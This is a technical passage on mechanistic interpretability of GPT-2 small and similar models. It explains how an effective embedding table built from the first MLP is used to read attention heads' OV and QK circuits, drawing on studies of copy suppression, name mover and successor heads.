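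**The residual stream after the first block** includes everything the first block does. Wang and colleagues used it to test whether certain late heads copy names. They took the stream at each name just after MLP0 and multiplied it by the head's OV matrix, as though the head attended only to that name. This avoids approximating position, attention or scale before MLP0. But it produces a separate vector for each occurrence of a token, and each vector includes information that attention 0 added from the context, such as whether a name has appeared before. The method suits a short list of names better than a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, most of which would rarely appear in the analyst's prompts.

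**The context-free residual state** comes from later in the stream, just before L10H7. McDougall and colleagues recorded it while running GPT-2 with all attention weights set to zero except those to the current token and the beginning-of-sequence token. It includes MLP0's output and everything layers 1 to 9 compute from the token alone. It matched the head's real attention more closely than MLP0(W_E) did, though not exactly.

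If the analyst sets the other positions' attention weights to zero after the softmax, the remaining weights still depend on the rest of the prompt, because the softmax has already divided the head's attention among all the positions. Blocking those positions before the softmax removes this dependence. A simple way to build the whole table is to run the model on 50,257 two-token prompts, each consisting of the beginning-of-sequence token and one vocabulary token. The second token can attend only to itself and the beginning-of-sequence token, so no intervention is necessary. Dooms and Wilhelm initialised their lookup tables from prompts like these.

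This shortcut puts every token in the second position of the text, which is unusual, and lets each head attend to only two positions. A head that normally attends to the previous word has to attend to something else, so its output could be unlike anything it produces in ordinary text. Including the middle layers also makes it unclear which component a head relies on. If L10H7 responds to a context-free state, the relevant part might have come from MLP0 or from an MLP several layers later. The shortcut is a fine test of how much a head's behaviour depends on single tokens, but it is less informative about the first MLP.

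**The average over many contexts** is the table of token averages m̄_t from the variance test, where it had the smallest possible error. The averages include typical positions and contributions from attention 0. We can get versions that correspond to the other constructions by adding W_E to each row or by averaging the entire stream at a later layer.

However, averaging requires enough text. The deletion experiment used three million positions, or about 60 per vocabulary token, but common words take up most of them. GPT-2 tokens such as " RandomRedditor" and "oreAndOnline" are so rare that the model's final bias gives them some of the lowest scores of any token, as TransformerLens shows. They may not occur in a sample at all, but MLP0(W_E) still has a row for each of them.

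Averages can also attribute the effects of context to the token. " York" usually follows " New", so if attention 0 passes information about the preceding word to MLP0, the average row for " York" will mostly represent the city in the United States. The average row is therefore a better prediction than MLP0(W_E) of what later heads receive in ordinary text, but MLP0(W_E) better describes what MLP0 does with " York" alone.

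MLP0(W_E) is a sensible starting point for surveying a head over the whole vocabulary, and repeating the calculation with W_E added takes almost no extra compute. If the top-ranked tokens change, either the head uses the original embedding or the scale of the rows matters, and the analyst should check the actual residual stream for a few dozen of those tokens before interpreting the results.

### A toy model in which the choice reverses the answer

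A model small enough to work out by hand shows how easily this can happen. Its residual stream has two coordinates, its vocabulary has three tokens, and its MLP has two neurons with a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The example omits position and attention, as well as normalisation, which would treat the three embeddings alike because they all have length 10.

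For an embedding (x₁, x₂), the neurons and the output of the MLP are

```
n₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 7)
n₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 4)
output = (½ n₂, n₁)
```

For " cat", with the embedding (6, 8), the first neuron gets −1 and stays at 0, while the second gets 4. The output is (2, 0). The other tokens work the same way:

| Token | W_E | n₁ | n₂ | MLP0(W_E) | MLP0(W_E) + W_E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| " cat" | (6, 8) | 0 | 4 | (2, 0) | (8, 8) |
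| " dog" | (8, 6) | 1 | 2 | (1, 1) | (9, 7) |
| " red" | (10, 0) | 3 | 0 | (0, 3) | (10, 3) |

Suppose a later head attends to tokens according to their first coordinate, so its reading direction is (1, 0). With MLP0(W_E) alone, the scores are 2 for " cat", 1 for " dog" and 0 for " red", so the head seems to favor " cat". With the embedding added, the scores are 8, 9 and 10, so it seems to favor " red". Rescaling the rows to equal length changes neither order.

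In this model the sum is correct because the head reads the total of both vectors in the stream. MLP0(W_E) fails because the original embeddings differ greatly along the reading direction r. The check described above would have caught this failure, since r · W_E[t] ranges from 6 to 10 while r · M[t] ranges only from 0 to 2. GPT-2's stream has 768 coordinates, which gives heads far more room to read in directions where W_E varies little, but whether a given head does so has to be measured.

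### Where the table does not apply

The attention heads in layer 0 run before MLP0, so only heads in layer 1 and later can receive its output. The OV and QK circuits of the layer 0 heads have to use W_E, together with W_pos where position matters. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* accordingly starts its analysis of GPT-2's first attention layer from the sum of the token and position embeddings. MLP0(W_E) would be the wrong input for the heads that detect repeated tokens, such as L0H1 and L0H10, even if it worked well for L10H7. Code that uses MLP0(W_E) for all 144 heads will get the 12 heads in layer 0 wrong.

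The table is also not a linear function of W_E, because the division by σ and GELU are both nonlinear. In general, no 768 by 768 matrix turns the embeddings into the rows of MLP0(W_E). In the toy model, the point halfway between the embeddings of " cat" and " red" is (8, 4). The MLP maps it to (0, 1), but the point halfway between their rows in the table is (1, 1.5). An analyst who finds a direction in W_E that separates plural nouns from singular ones therefore can't look up that direction in the effective embedding. They would have to compare the table's rows for plural and singular nouns, and the difference between a noun's plural and singular rows might vary from noun to noun even if the difference between the embeddings were constant.

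The effective embedding table contains one computed vector for each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and does not cover any other input. This is enough for multiplying out an OV or QK circuit, where every input is a single token. To trace the effect of a small change to an embedding, or to work with a mixture of several tokens' embeddings, the analyst has to run MLP0 itself on the new vector.

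## Using the table to read what an attention head writes

With a vector for every token, an analyst can calculate what a head would write after attending to any word in the vocabulary. The calculation is Elhage and colleagues' OV circuit with the effective embedding in place of W_E:

```
W_U W_OV MLP0(W_E)
```

*Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong et al., 2023) calls this product the *effective OV circuit*. In this order of multiplication each token's vector is a column, so the table M built earlier must be transposed. The result has one column for each source token (a token the head might attend to) and one row for each token whose logit the head might change.

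Here is a corner of such a matrix, with invented numbers:

| Logit added to | Attending to " Monday" | Attending to " Tuesday" | Attending to " Wednesday" |
|---|---|---|---|
| " Monday" | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| " Tuesday" | 2.0 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| " Wednesday" | 1.1 | 1.9 | 0.4 |

The first column shows that full attention to " Monday" raises " Tuesday" more than the other two days. A copying head would have each column's largest value on the diagonal, and a head that suppresses whatever it attends to would have each column's most negative value there. In this example the diagonal values are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, and the first two columns peak one row below the diagonal, so the head promotes the next day of the week.

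Only differences within a column matter, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged. In the first column, " Tuesday" gains 1.5 more than " Monday", which would multiply its odds relative to " Monday" by about 4.5.

The change in a real sentence is usually much smaller. If the head gives " Monday" an attention weight of 0.4, the difference shrinks to 0.6. The final LayerNorm then divides the whole stream by its σ. If σ is 10, the difference becomes 0.06 and the odds change by about 6 per cent. These two factors, like the rescaling of the table's rows, don't change the order within a column, so the studies below mostly count ranks. Wang and colleagues tried to account for the final LayerNorm when they measured how strongly heads write towards names, and found that this complicated the calculation without changing the results much.

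The product also leaves out the layers between the head and the output. A head in layer 3 may write a vector that only a head in layer 7 uses, and the layer 3 head's OV circuit could then look like noise. This matters little for L10H7. When McDougall and colleagues mean-ablated its direct path to the logits, the loss rose by 0.0102, compared with 0.0016 for all the paths through later components. About half of the 0.0016 came through L11H10. Among the heads in layers 0 to 8, however, only L8H10 had more than a small direct effect on the loss, so the effective OV circuit is mainly useful for late heads.

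The part of MLP0's output that all tokens share, including the bias b_out, can also push the same few output tokens to the top of every column. If the same odd words top thousands of columns, the analyst can subtract the average column from each one and rank again.

A program doesn't need to store the full matrix, which takes up 10 gigabytes in single precision. It can compute the columns for a thousand source tokens at a time and record only the rank of each diagonal entry and the ten highest and lowest tokens.

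### Heads that copy names

Wang and colleagues applied an early version of this method to indirect object identification. They had found three heads, L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, that strongly raise the logit of the correct name at the end of the sentence. These heads attend to that name with an average weight of 0.59. The researchers called them *name mover heads* and suspected that they copy whatever name they attend to.

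To check this, they multiplied the residual stream after the first block by each head's OV matrix, converted the result to logits and looked for the name among the top five. A head's *copy score* is the percentage of 1,000 samples in which the name appeared there. All three name movers scored above 95 per cent, while the average head scored below 20 per cent.

Five tokens chosen at random would include the name about once in 10,000 tries, so the average is far above chance. But that average could come from a minority of heads that copy nearly every name while the rest copy none, so a typical head doesn't necessarily copy one name in five.

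Two other heads, L10H7 and L11H10, lower the logit of the correct name. For these *negative name mover heads*, Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of the OV matrix, so the top five logits were those the head would lower most. The copy score was then 98 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for an average head.

They also compared the weights with the heads' behaviour on 500 sentences from the task. The more attention a name mover gave to a name, the further its output pointed in the direction that raises that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. The OV matrices therefore agree with the heads' behaviour, at least for names in these templates.

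The copy scores are weaker evidence about MLP0 in particular. The residual stream after the first block still contains W_E, so a head that copied names using only W_E could get the same score.

### One head across the whole vocabulary

McDougall and colleagues extended the test of L10H7 from names to every token and used MLP0(W_E) as the input. They call the head's behaviour *copy suppression*. In their example, the text is "All's fair in love and", and earlier layers predict " love" because it has already appeared. L10H7 attends back to " love" and lowers its logit, which makes the correct word, " war", more likely.

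If L10H7 did this for tokens in general, the diagonal entries of its effective OV circuit should be among the most negative in their columns. For 84.70 per cent of the vocabulary, the token itself was one of the ten that the head suppressed most, compared with 0.02 per cent expected from a head that treated tokens at random. For 98.86 per cent, the token was in the most suppressed 5 per cent of its column, which is a much looser criterion, since 5 per cent of a column is about 2,500 tokens. The version that McDougall and colleagues published at the BlackboxNLP workshop in November 2024 gives the same figures.

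Expecting the token to always come first would be unreasonable, because each head in GPT-2 small passes its information through only 64 dimensions. L10H7 therefore can't write an independent direction for each of 50,257 tokens, and whatever it writes to suppress " prisons" will probably also suppress " prison".

### The tokens L10H7 does not suppress

About 7,700 tokens fail the top-ten test. The ones that L10H7 suppresses least are almost all function words, such as " of", " that", " their", " as", " for", " the", " in" and " to". They also include " nevertheless" and the marker GPT-2 uses to separate documents.

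McDougall and colleagues also drew ten exceptions at random: " plainly", " utterly", " enhance", " obtaining", " entire", " Before", "eering", ".)", " holding" and " unnamed". Only " Before" is a connective, although they describe many of the exceptions that way. The scarcity of nouns is a clearer pattern. It is unclear which set they sampled from, because in this part of the study they report 3,724 exceptions and suppression of 92.59 per cent of tokens, but elsewhere they give 84.70 per cent. A looser cut-off than the top ten would explain the difference, but they don't mention one in either version of the paper.

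There are several possible reasons why L10H7 does not suppress function words. McDougall and colleagues point out that seeing " the" or " of" does not make the word more likely to appear later, whereas seeing " Beijing" does. Earlier layers would then not predict " the" just because it had already appeared, and L10H7 would have no such prediction to correct. McDougall and colleagues also note that function words have shorter unembedding vectors than the average token, which might make the model less likely to predict them overconfidently.

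The shorter vectors could also affect the test. A diagonal entry is the dot product of the head's output with the token's unembedding vector, so a shorter vector brings the entry closer to zero. Suppose the head's output has length 10 and points away from a function word whose unembedding vector has length 3, with a cosine of −0.5. The word's logit falls by 15. Another token with a vector of length 4 and a cosine of only −0.4 falls by 16 and ranks as more suppressed, even though the head's output points less directly away from it. With enough such tokens, the function word drops out of the top ten. Ranking by cosine instead of by logit would show how many exceptions arise this way. The logits still determine the model's predictions, so in practice L10H7 does little to these words whatever the reason.

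The exceptions include function words, which make up a large part of ordinary English text, so the 84.70 per cent figure may be a poor guide to how often the head suppresses a token in practice.

### From the table to real text

To see whether the table predicts the head's behaviour, McDougall and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on OpenWebText and collected every pair of source and destination positions where L10H7's attention exceeded 10 per cent. For each pair, they calculated how the information the head moved from the source position directly affected the logits. In 78.24 per cent of pairs, the source token was among the ten most suppressed tokens.

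This calculation uses the vectors the head received, including position, context and everything layers 1 to 9 had added. Its result was still within about six points of the result from the weights. That is good evidence that the table describes what L10H7 writes when it attends strongly to something.

However, one percentage counts each vocabulary token once, while the other counts a token each time the head attends to it. The gap could reflect context that the table omits, or it could mean only that the head often attends to tokens it suppresses less well. Both effects could even be large and partly cancel. One could separate them by looking up each source token's column in the effective OV circuit and comparing its ten most suppressed tokens with those in the real sentence, pair by pair.

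In 42 per cent of pairs, the source token was in the top ten but not first. McDougall and colleagues found that in 90 per cent of these cases, the most suppressed token was a close relative that differed in capitalisation, a leading space or being singular rather than plural, or that shared the same root. In a text about Berkeley, the head attended to the fragment "keley" and most strongly suppressed the full token " Berkeley". The average cosine similarity between the source token and its relative was 0.52, which they consider too low to explain the whole effect. They suggest that L10H7 suppresses a word together with its relatives, so a count based on the diagonal alone understates how regular the head is. The relatives are easy to see at the top of each column.

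Another experiment measured how much of the head's effect the diagonal accounts for. McDougall and colleagues took what L10H7 moved from each source token and kept only the part along that token's own unembedding vector, and only when it lowered the token's logit. They discarded everything else the head wrote. They then compared the model's output distribution with the original, using

```
effect explained = 1 − D_restricted / D_ablated
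```

where D_restricted is the average KL divergence from the original predictions after this restriction, and D_ablated is the same quantity after mean-ablating the head's direct effect. The restricted head retained 81.1 per cent of the effect. A single number per source token therefore captures most of what L10H7 contributes to the output.

Heads that don't suppress copies can also score fairly well on this measure, though. Similar restrictions preserved more than half of the effect of many such heads in the last three layers. When McDougall and colleagues also limited which source tokens L10H7 could respond to, it scored 76.9 per cent, higher than any of those heads.

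### Heads that count upwards

Copying and suppression both appear on the diagonal. Gould and colleagues looked for a pattern off the diagonal: *successor heads*, which attend to "Monday" and promote "Tuesday". They tested eight sets of tokens:

- the numbers from 1 to 200
- number words from "one" to "twenty"
- "first" to "tenth"
- days of the week
- abbreviated days
- months
- abbreviated months
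- the letters of the alphabet

To score a head on "Monday", they took the "Monday" column of its effective OV circuit and looked only at the rows for days. The head succeeded if "Tuesday" had the highest logit of the seven. A head's *successor score* is the proportion of tokens on which it succeeds, and a head that scores above one half counts as a successor head. Sunday's successor is Monday and December's is January, but the other sequences don't wrap around.

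Guessing would succeed once in seven tries for days and once in 200 for numbers, so a successor score above one half can't be luck. But "Tuesday" only needs a higher logit than the other days, and an unrelated word may have a higher logit than any of them. Wang and colleagues' copy score, by contrast, compares a name with the entire vocabulary. Numbers also make up 200 of the 294 basic tokens, before counting variants such as those with a leading space, so a head that could only increment numbers might still qualify. Gould and colleagues therefore also plotted the score for each kind of sequence in three of the models.

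They found successor heads in models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 families, with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters. Some models, including GPT-2 Large, had none. Such heads are rare within a model. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, the best head, L12H0, scored eight times as high as the next best. As a further check, they tried Roman numerals, which were not in the original set. All the Pythia models they tested did well, but the original Llama-7B did not.

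The step from one item to the next, such as from "January" to "February", seems to take place in the head rather than in MLP0. Gould and colleagues tested whether MLP0's output already contains the successor in GPT-2 small and Pythia-1.4B. They used the *tuned lens*, a variant of the logit lens that adds a trained transformation for each layer. Applied just after MLP0, it gave the correct successor less than 1 per cent of the time. It more often produced common two-word phrases, such as " first" followed by " time" or " Sunday" followed by " morning".

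The full columns contain information that the score misses because it uses only the highest logit. In Pythia-1.4B's successor head, later items in a sequence tend to have higher logits than earlier ones. For example, "third" raises the logit of "seventh" more than that of "first".

The score also gives little information about what else the head does. Gould and colleagues ran Pythia-1.4B on 128 passages of 512 tokens and looked for predictions that got worse when they mean-ablated the direct effect of L12H0. Counting upwards accounted for about 38 per cent of the head's reduction in loss. The head also helped to complete acronyms. After attending to "Defense", for example, it could promote "OSD", whose last letter is the first letter of "Defense". Testing only days, months and numbers could not have revealed that behaviour, although the columns for ordinary words might have. The weights did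 reliably identify the head's role in counting. In all 64 numbered lists that Gould and colleagues collected, removing L12H0 reduced the logit of the correct next item more than removing any other head did.

### Choosing heads by where they attend

Searching for successor heads by their attention patterns takes less compute. In a sequence such as "Monday Tuesday Wednesday", a head that promotes the next item would presumably attend to "Wednesday", the current position. Xu (2026) tested this in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, a June 2026 preprint, using Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which each have about a billion active parameters. OLMoE 1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

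Xu gave each model 118 sequences of five items and selected the five heads that attended most strongly to the current position relative to other positions. He then mean-ablated those heads and compared the damage with that from removing five random heads in the same layers, repeating the random choice ten times.

| Model | Accuracy before ablation | Change without the selected heads | Change without random heads |
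|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 78.8% | −38.1 points | −21.0 ± 29.5 points |
| OLMo 1B | 80.5% | −80.5 points | −57.5 ± 18.1 points |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 76.3% | −1.7 points | −21.3 ± 31.7 points |

In OLMoE, removing the selected heads had almost no effect, whereas removing a set of heads that attend to the previous token lowered the score by 57.6 points. In OLMo, removing the selected heads did a lot of damage, but removing random heads from the same layer did nearly as much. Pythia's top candidate gave 91 per cent of its attention to the previous token and only 7 per cent to the current one. It ranked highly because it gave so little to anything else.

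Xu concludes that the right attention pattern is not enough to show that a head matters for a task. The results don't contradict Gould and colleagues, whose definition depends on what a head writes and not on its attention, and they illustrate why that choice was sensible. All five OLMo candidates were in layer 0, where the effective OV circuit does not apply.

There is some reason to be careful with the preprint's numbers. Xu reports that GPT-2 small assigns a higher probability to the correct name than to the repeated one in only 57 per cent of sentences about indirect objects, while Wang and colleagues found 99.3 per cent on very similar sentences. A gap that large suggests that the two set-ups differ in some way that may affect other results too. The comparison with random heads is less likely to be affected, since both sides use the same prompts.

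### Plain W_E in place of the table

None of these results shows how much worse the OV circuit would be with W_E. McDougall et al. and Gould et al. both used MLP0(W_E) for their vocabulary-wide and successor scores, and the name mover scores come from vectors that contain both W_E and MLP0's output. The evidence for using MLP0(W_E) here is the knockout and deletion experiments, and the readable results it gives.

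An experiment by Gould and colleagues suggests why the choice might matter. They found that applying W_U directly to MLP0's output for a token gives words that might follow the token, not the token itself. They then trained a linear map to convert MLP0's outputs into vectors that W_U would decode as the original token. On 1,000 held-out tokens, the map recovered the right token 97.4 per cent of the time. MLP0's output therefore contains the token's identity, but in different directions from the ones that W_U decodes. A head that copies tokens from MLP0 has to make this conversion, so its OV matrix should map one set of directions to the other. If the analyst supplies W_E instead, the OV matrix is applied to vectors in the wrong directions, and the diagonal may show nothing of interest.

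The opposite mistake is also possible in GPT-2 small. Because the model ties its embedding and unembedding matrices, a head that passes part of its input straight through would have a strong diagonal with W_E, even if W_E doesn't supply most of what the head copies in a real sentence.

Running the top-ten test for L10H7 with W_E, MLP0(W_E) and their sum would take little extra work and would show how sensitive the 84.70 per cent is to the choice. It would not settle which vector the head uses, since two tables can both give strong diagonals. To find that out, one can split the real residual stream at a source position into W_E[t], MLP0's output and everything else. With σ at the head's input fixed at its actual value, the map through W_U W_OV is linear, so the contributions to the token's logit add up exactly. For example, if the head lowers " love" by 3.0, with 0.2 coming from W_E, 2.1 from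 MLP0 and 0.7 from the rest (again with invented numbers), then the table, rather than plain W_E, is the right input for that token.

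## Using the table to read what an attention head attends to

To read a head's QK circuit, an analyst has to choose a table of vectors for the position the head attends from (the query side) and one for the positions it could attend to (the key side). The same table won't always suit both, because the head may use different kinds of information at the two positions.

When L10H7 attends from " and" back to " love" in "All's fair in love and", the word " and" does little to explain it. What matters is the prediction that earlier layers have already written at that position, as a vector that W_U decodes as " love". McDougall and colleagues therefore used the rows of W_U as queries and the rows of the effective embedding as keys:

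```
W_U W_QK MLP0(W_E)
```

Each row of the result stands for a token the model might be predicting, and each column for a token that might be in the context. Here is a corner of such a matrix, with invented numbers:

| Predicted token | Key " fair" | Key " in" | Key " love" |
|---|---|---|---|
| " fair" | 30 | 14 | 22 |
| " in" | 6 | 16 | 8 |
| " love" | 8 | 4 | 24 |

GPT-2 small divides each score by 8, the square root of the head's 64 dimensions, and then applies a softmax across the keys. If these three tokens were the whole context and the model were predicting " love", the scaled scores would be 1, 0.5 and 3, and " love" would get 82 per cent of the attention.

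The softmax treats each row separately, so only differences within a row matter. The key " love" has similar scores in the first and third rows, 22 and 24, but it gets only 24 per cent of the attention when the model is predicting " fair". For the OV circuit, the analyst instead compares entries within a column.

The product also leaves out the biases that the head adds to its queries and keys. With those included, the score before division is

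```
(W_Q x + b_Q) · (W_K y + b_K)
```

where x is the query-side vector and y the key-side vector. The terms that contain b_K are the same for every key, so they cancel in the softmax. The term b_Q · W_K y does not cancel, and it can make some tokens attract attention whatever the query is. McDougall and colleagues found that including the biases hardly changed their results for L10H7.

### L10H7 across the vocabulary

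If L10H7 attends to tokens that the model is already predicting, the largest entry in each row should be on the diagonal. McDougall and colleagues found that it was for 95.72 per cent of the vocabulary, or all but about 2,150 tokens. This is a demanding test because each diagonal entry has to be larger than the more than 50,000 other entries in its row.

A control by McDougall and colleagues suggests that L10H7 does more than match similar vectors. Because of the tied embeddings, the query and key for " love" come from nearly the same vector, so the head could have been giving high scores to similar vectors whether or not one of them represented a prediction. The control used the effective embedding on both sides, so the query and key for each token came from the same vector. If the head only matched similar vectors, the diagonal should have been at least as strong, but its entries ranked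 much lower.

McDougall and colleagues also calculated the median rank of the diagonal entry for several other pairs of tables. A rank of 1 means the token's own key had the highest score in its row. An unrelated head would have a median rank of about 25,000.

| Head | Query table | Keys from W_E | Keys from MLP0(W_E) | Keys from MLP0(W_E) + W_E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L10H7 | W_U | 166 | 1 | 1 |
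| L10H7 | MLP0(W_E) + W_E | 4,171 | 79 | 78 |
| L3H0 | W_U | 3,491 | 1,937 | 1,910 |
| L3H0 | MLP0(W_E) + W_E | 8,163 | 2 | 2 |

L3H0 is a duplicate-token head, which attends from a token to earlier copies of the same token. Its diagonal is strong when the queries represent the current token and weak when they represent a prediction, the reverse of L10H7's pattern. The control therefore distinguishes the two kinds of head. However, L10H7's median rank of 78 is still within the top 0.2 per cent of the vocabulary, so L10H7 also has some tendency to match a token with itself.

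For the name mover heads, the best median rank with any pair of tables was 561, which is far better than chance but much worse than for L10H7 or L3H0. Name movers still give the correct name more than half of their attention in indirect object identification, so they must rely on information that isn't in a table of single tokens, such as which of the two names has already appeared twice.

The W_E column provides a comparison for the QK circuit that is missing for the OV circuit. L10H7's median rank worsens from 1 to 166 when W_U is the query table and W_E is the key table, even though each token is then compared with nearly the same vector. For L3H0, replacing MLP0(W_E) with W_E on the key side worsens the median rank from 2 to 8,163. An analyst who used W_E would probably not have recognised L3H0 as a duplicate-token head.

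But adding W_E to the keys makes almost no difference to either head. This is good evidence that MLP0's output replaces the original embedding on the key side. The weights of both heads align with the directions in which MLP0 writes a token's identity, and the original embedding adds little in those directions.

### How well the weights predict attention in real text

Ranks in an idealised matrix don't directly show the attention weights in a sentence. To compare the two, McDougall and colleagues took the 5 per cent of next-token predictions in OpenWebText where L10H7 reduced the loss most. For each prediction, they chose the two tokens the head attended to most, excluding the beginning-of-sequence token.

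They then replaced the vector L10H7 read at each chosen position with its projection onto the effective embedding of the token there. If k is the original key-side vector and m is the token's row in the table, the projection is

```
k_projected = ((k · m) / ‖m‖²) m
```

This keeps only the part of k that points along m. If the effective embedding captured what the head attends to, the attention should have stayed about the same.

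The average attention to these tokens was 0.21. The projection lowered attention by a median of 0.09, and by 0.19 or more for a quarter of the tokens. McDougall and colleagues concluded that the effective embedding does not faithfully capture the model's attention.

Repeating the experiment with the context-free residual state, which also includes what layers 1 to 9 compute from the token alone, gave a median change of −0.06. So about a third of the median loss comes from leaving out what the model can compute without the other words in the text. The rest probably comes mostly from context.

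These losses can occur even though the diagonal entry is the largest in 95.72 per cent of rows, because ranking first depends only on having the highest score, whereas attention depends on how far that score is above the others. Suppose a token gets 21 per cent of the attention and its score, after the division by 8, falls by 0.67 while the other scores stay the same. Its attention drops to 12 per cent, but it still ranks first if it was ahead of every other vocabulary token by more than 0.67.

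Real text also changes what " love" competes with for attention. The matrix compares it with the rest of the vocabulary, most of which is unrelated to it, but a document has only a few hundred positions, including the first, which often receives a head's spare attention. The matrix doesn't show whether " love" would score higher than the first position, so it can't predict whether L10H7 will attend to " love" strongly or hardly at all.

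The experiment may somewhat exaggerate the table's failure because it selected tokens that already had high attention. Some of these tokens will have had high attention partly because of details that the projection removes, so even a good approximation would tend to lower their attention. Measuring the change at positions chosen regardless of attention would show how large this effect is. But the selected cases are also the ones where L10H7 contributes most to the model, so an explanation of the head has to hold for them.

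### What is missing from the query

The query side has a similar problem. Across OpenWebText, L10H7 mostly acts on predicted tokens. McDougall and colleagues kept the head's real attention weights but mean-ablated what it moved from every source token except the 5 per cent that the model predicted most strongly at that point. This preserved 95.2 per cent of the head's effect, measured by KL divergence.

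McDougall and colleagues got a different result when they tested whether the unembedding directions could produce those attention weights. They recalculated the score for each context token T using only the part of the query-side vector along T's own row of W_U, and left the head's output untouched. This recovered only 25 per cent of the effect.

The recalculated attention often missed proper nouns. A capitalised word received the most attention nine times as often in the real head as in the simplified one. McDougall and colleagues therefore let the query include the directions of closely related tokens, such as the plural or the capitalised form, and trained a scaling factor and an offset for every token in the vocabulary. This raised the figure to 61 per cent. Even then, in 39 of the 57 severe failures among 6,000 cases, the real head attended most to a capitalised word.

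Those failures look like copy suppression that the simplified query missed, rather than a second, unrelated function of the head. Another result supports this. On the most important predictions, McDougall and colleagues projected the query onto the unembedding direction in one experiment and onto everything perpendicular to it in another. The resulting changes in attention were correlated, which suggests that the two parts of the query usually work together. What the perpendicular part represents is unknown.

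In *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a retrospective on the project, McDougall, Conmy and Rushing write that they were long convinced the unembedding was the main query input, because they had only run experiments that made it look that way. The causal projection changed their minds. They list the query as the main limitation of their work. The same mistake is easy to make with any QK matrix, since a strong diagonal shows that a head would respond to a vector but not that the vector makes up most of the head's input.

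### Splitting an attention score into its sources

An analyst can find out what a head receives by splitting its attention score into contributions from earlier components. As with the OV circuit, this requires fixing the LayerNorm scale at its actual value. The score then splits into one term for every pair of components:

```
qᵀ W_QK k = Σ_a Σ_b q_aᵀ W_QK k_b
```

Here q_a is what component a wrote at the query position and k_b is what component b wrote at the key position.

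McDougall and colleagues applied this to L10H7 in indirect object identification. In the sentence about Mary and John, the head attends from the end to " Mary" more than to the first " John". To explain this difference, they used

```
Δs = qᵀ W_QK (k_Mary − k_John)
```

The two largest terms paired MLP0 on the key side with the name mover heads L9H9 and L9H6 on the query side. This fits the explanation based on the weights, in which the name movers predict " Mary" and L10H7 matches that prediction with MLP0's output at " Mary".

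The other eight of the ten largest terms involved L0H1 and MLPs 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7 on the key side. MLP0 is therefore the most important source of the key, but several middle MLPs also contribute. This may be why the context-free residual state gave better results than MLP0(W_E). The token embedding is not among the ten largest terms, which agrees with the table of median ranks, where adding W_E to the keys made almost no difference to L10H7.

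McDougall and colleagues then split each name mover's contribution to the query into a part along the unembedding of the correct name and a part perpendicular to it. For both name movers, the perpendicular part mattered slightly more, but adding more of the unembedding direction to the query also made L10H7 attend more to the name.

But L10H7 depends on the name movers' contribution to attend more to one name than the other. When McDougall and colleagues replaced that contribution with one from sentences containing unrelated names, L10H7 paid almost equal attention to the two names, with an average difference of 0.08.

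The link between name movers and later heads is also visible in the weights, if one uses what a name mover would write as the query:

```
MLP0(W_E)ᵀ W_OVᵀ W_QK MLP0(W_E)
```

W_OV belongs to the name mover and W_QK to the later head. For each of 141 names, McDougall and colleagues ranked the diagonal entry within its column. A median rank near 1 would mean that the later head attends to a name once a name mover has copied it, and a median near 141 would mean that it avoids the name. L10H7 and L11H10 attended more to copied names. The backup heads, which become active when researchers ablate the name movers, attended less. This helps to explain why the ablation activates them, since the name movers' output no longer reduces their attention to the name.

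These decompositions come from one narrow task. A head can behave quite differently on broad data, according to the Transformer Circuits Thread's description of HeadVis, a tool for studying heads in larger models. HeadVis attributes attention to the learned directions of a sparse autoencoder rather than to whole tokens. McDougall and colleagues suggest using sparse autoencoders similarly to look for the missing part of L10H7's query.

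### A head that attends to related words but not to copies

L1H5 is simpler in one respect, because its attention seems to depend only on the tokens at the two positions. *The Self-Hating Attention Head* (2025), a write-up of a short research project, describes its behaviour. "Cat" attends to "dog" and "horse", and "Monday" to "Tuesday" and "Friday". But a token doesn't attend to itself or other copies of itself, and if there is no related word in the text, it attends to the beginning-of-sequence token.

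The researchers tested this with shuffled lists of words from several categories, such as "blue sad cat purple purple 24 blue cat". For each position, they added up the attention that L1H5 gave to different words from the same category. They scored the position as −ln P, where P is this total, and averaged the scores over positions. A lower score means more attention to the expected words. For example, a token that gives them 60 per cent of its attention scores 0.51, while one that gives them 10 per cent scores 2.30. L1H5's score was unusually low compared with the model's other heads.

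They then mean-ablated each of the components that come before layer 1. Removing the variation in the position embeddings or in attention 0 had almost no effect. Removing it from W_E or from MLP0 disrupted the behaviour, as did intervening on the residual stream around MLP0. They therefore used both vectors, on both sides of the QK circuit:

```
E = MLP0(W_E) + W_E
scores = E W_QK Eᵀ
```

Each token's vector is a row of E. The resulting map shows high scores within categories and low scores on the diagonal. For "red", the ten highest-scoring tokens include several versions of "green" and "blue", as well as "Yellow" and "White", but no version of "red". Clustering about 3,000 common tokens by their scores also produced groups of related words.

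This is good evidence of token dependence for L1H5. The word lists contained repeated tokens, which some heads in attention 0 detect, yet ablating attention 0 had little effect. However, shuffled lists have no grammar or phrases, so attention 0 may contribute more to L1H5's input in ordinary sentences.

### How one matrix can favour related words over identical ones

When the researchers plotted L1H5's scores against the cosine similarity of each pair of tokens, the average score peaked at a similarity of about 0.95 rather than at 1. Most measures of similarity, by contrast, give a vector its highest score with itself.

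To explain this, they split W_QK into a symmetric and a skew-symmetric part:

```
W_sym  = (W_QK + W_QKᵀ) / 2
W_skew = (W_QK − W_QKᵀ) / 2
```

A token's score with itself depends only on W_sym, because the skew-symmetric part adds nothing to it. Swapping x and y reverses the sign of x W_skew yᵀ, so when x and y are the same vector, the result equals its own negative and must be zero. This argument doesn't apply to L10H7, whose query and key for the same token come from different tables. For L1H5, W_sym alone reproduced the whole pattern, including the high scores between related words.

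A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues λ_i and perpendicular eigenvectors p_i. The score between two tokens becomes

```
x W_sym yᵀ = Σ_i λ_i (p_i · x)(p_i · y)
```

and when y is the same as x, each term is λ_i (p_i · x)². Because the square can't be negative, a direction with a negative eigenvalue always lowers a token's score with itself. It can still raise the score between two different tokens if they lie on opposite sides of that direction.

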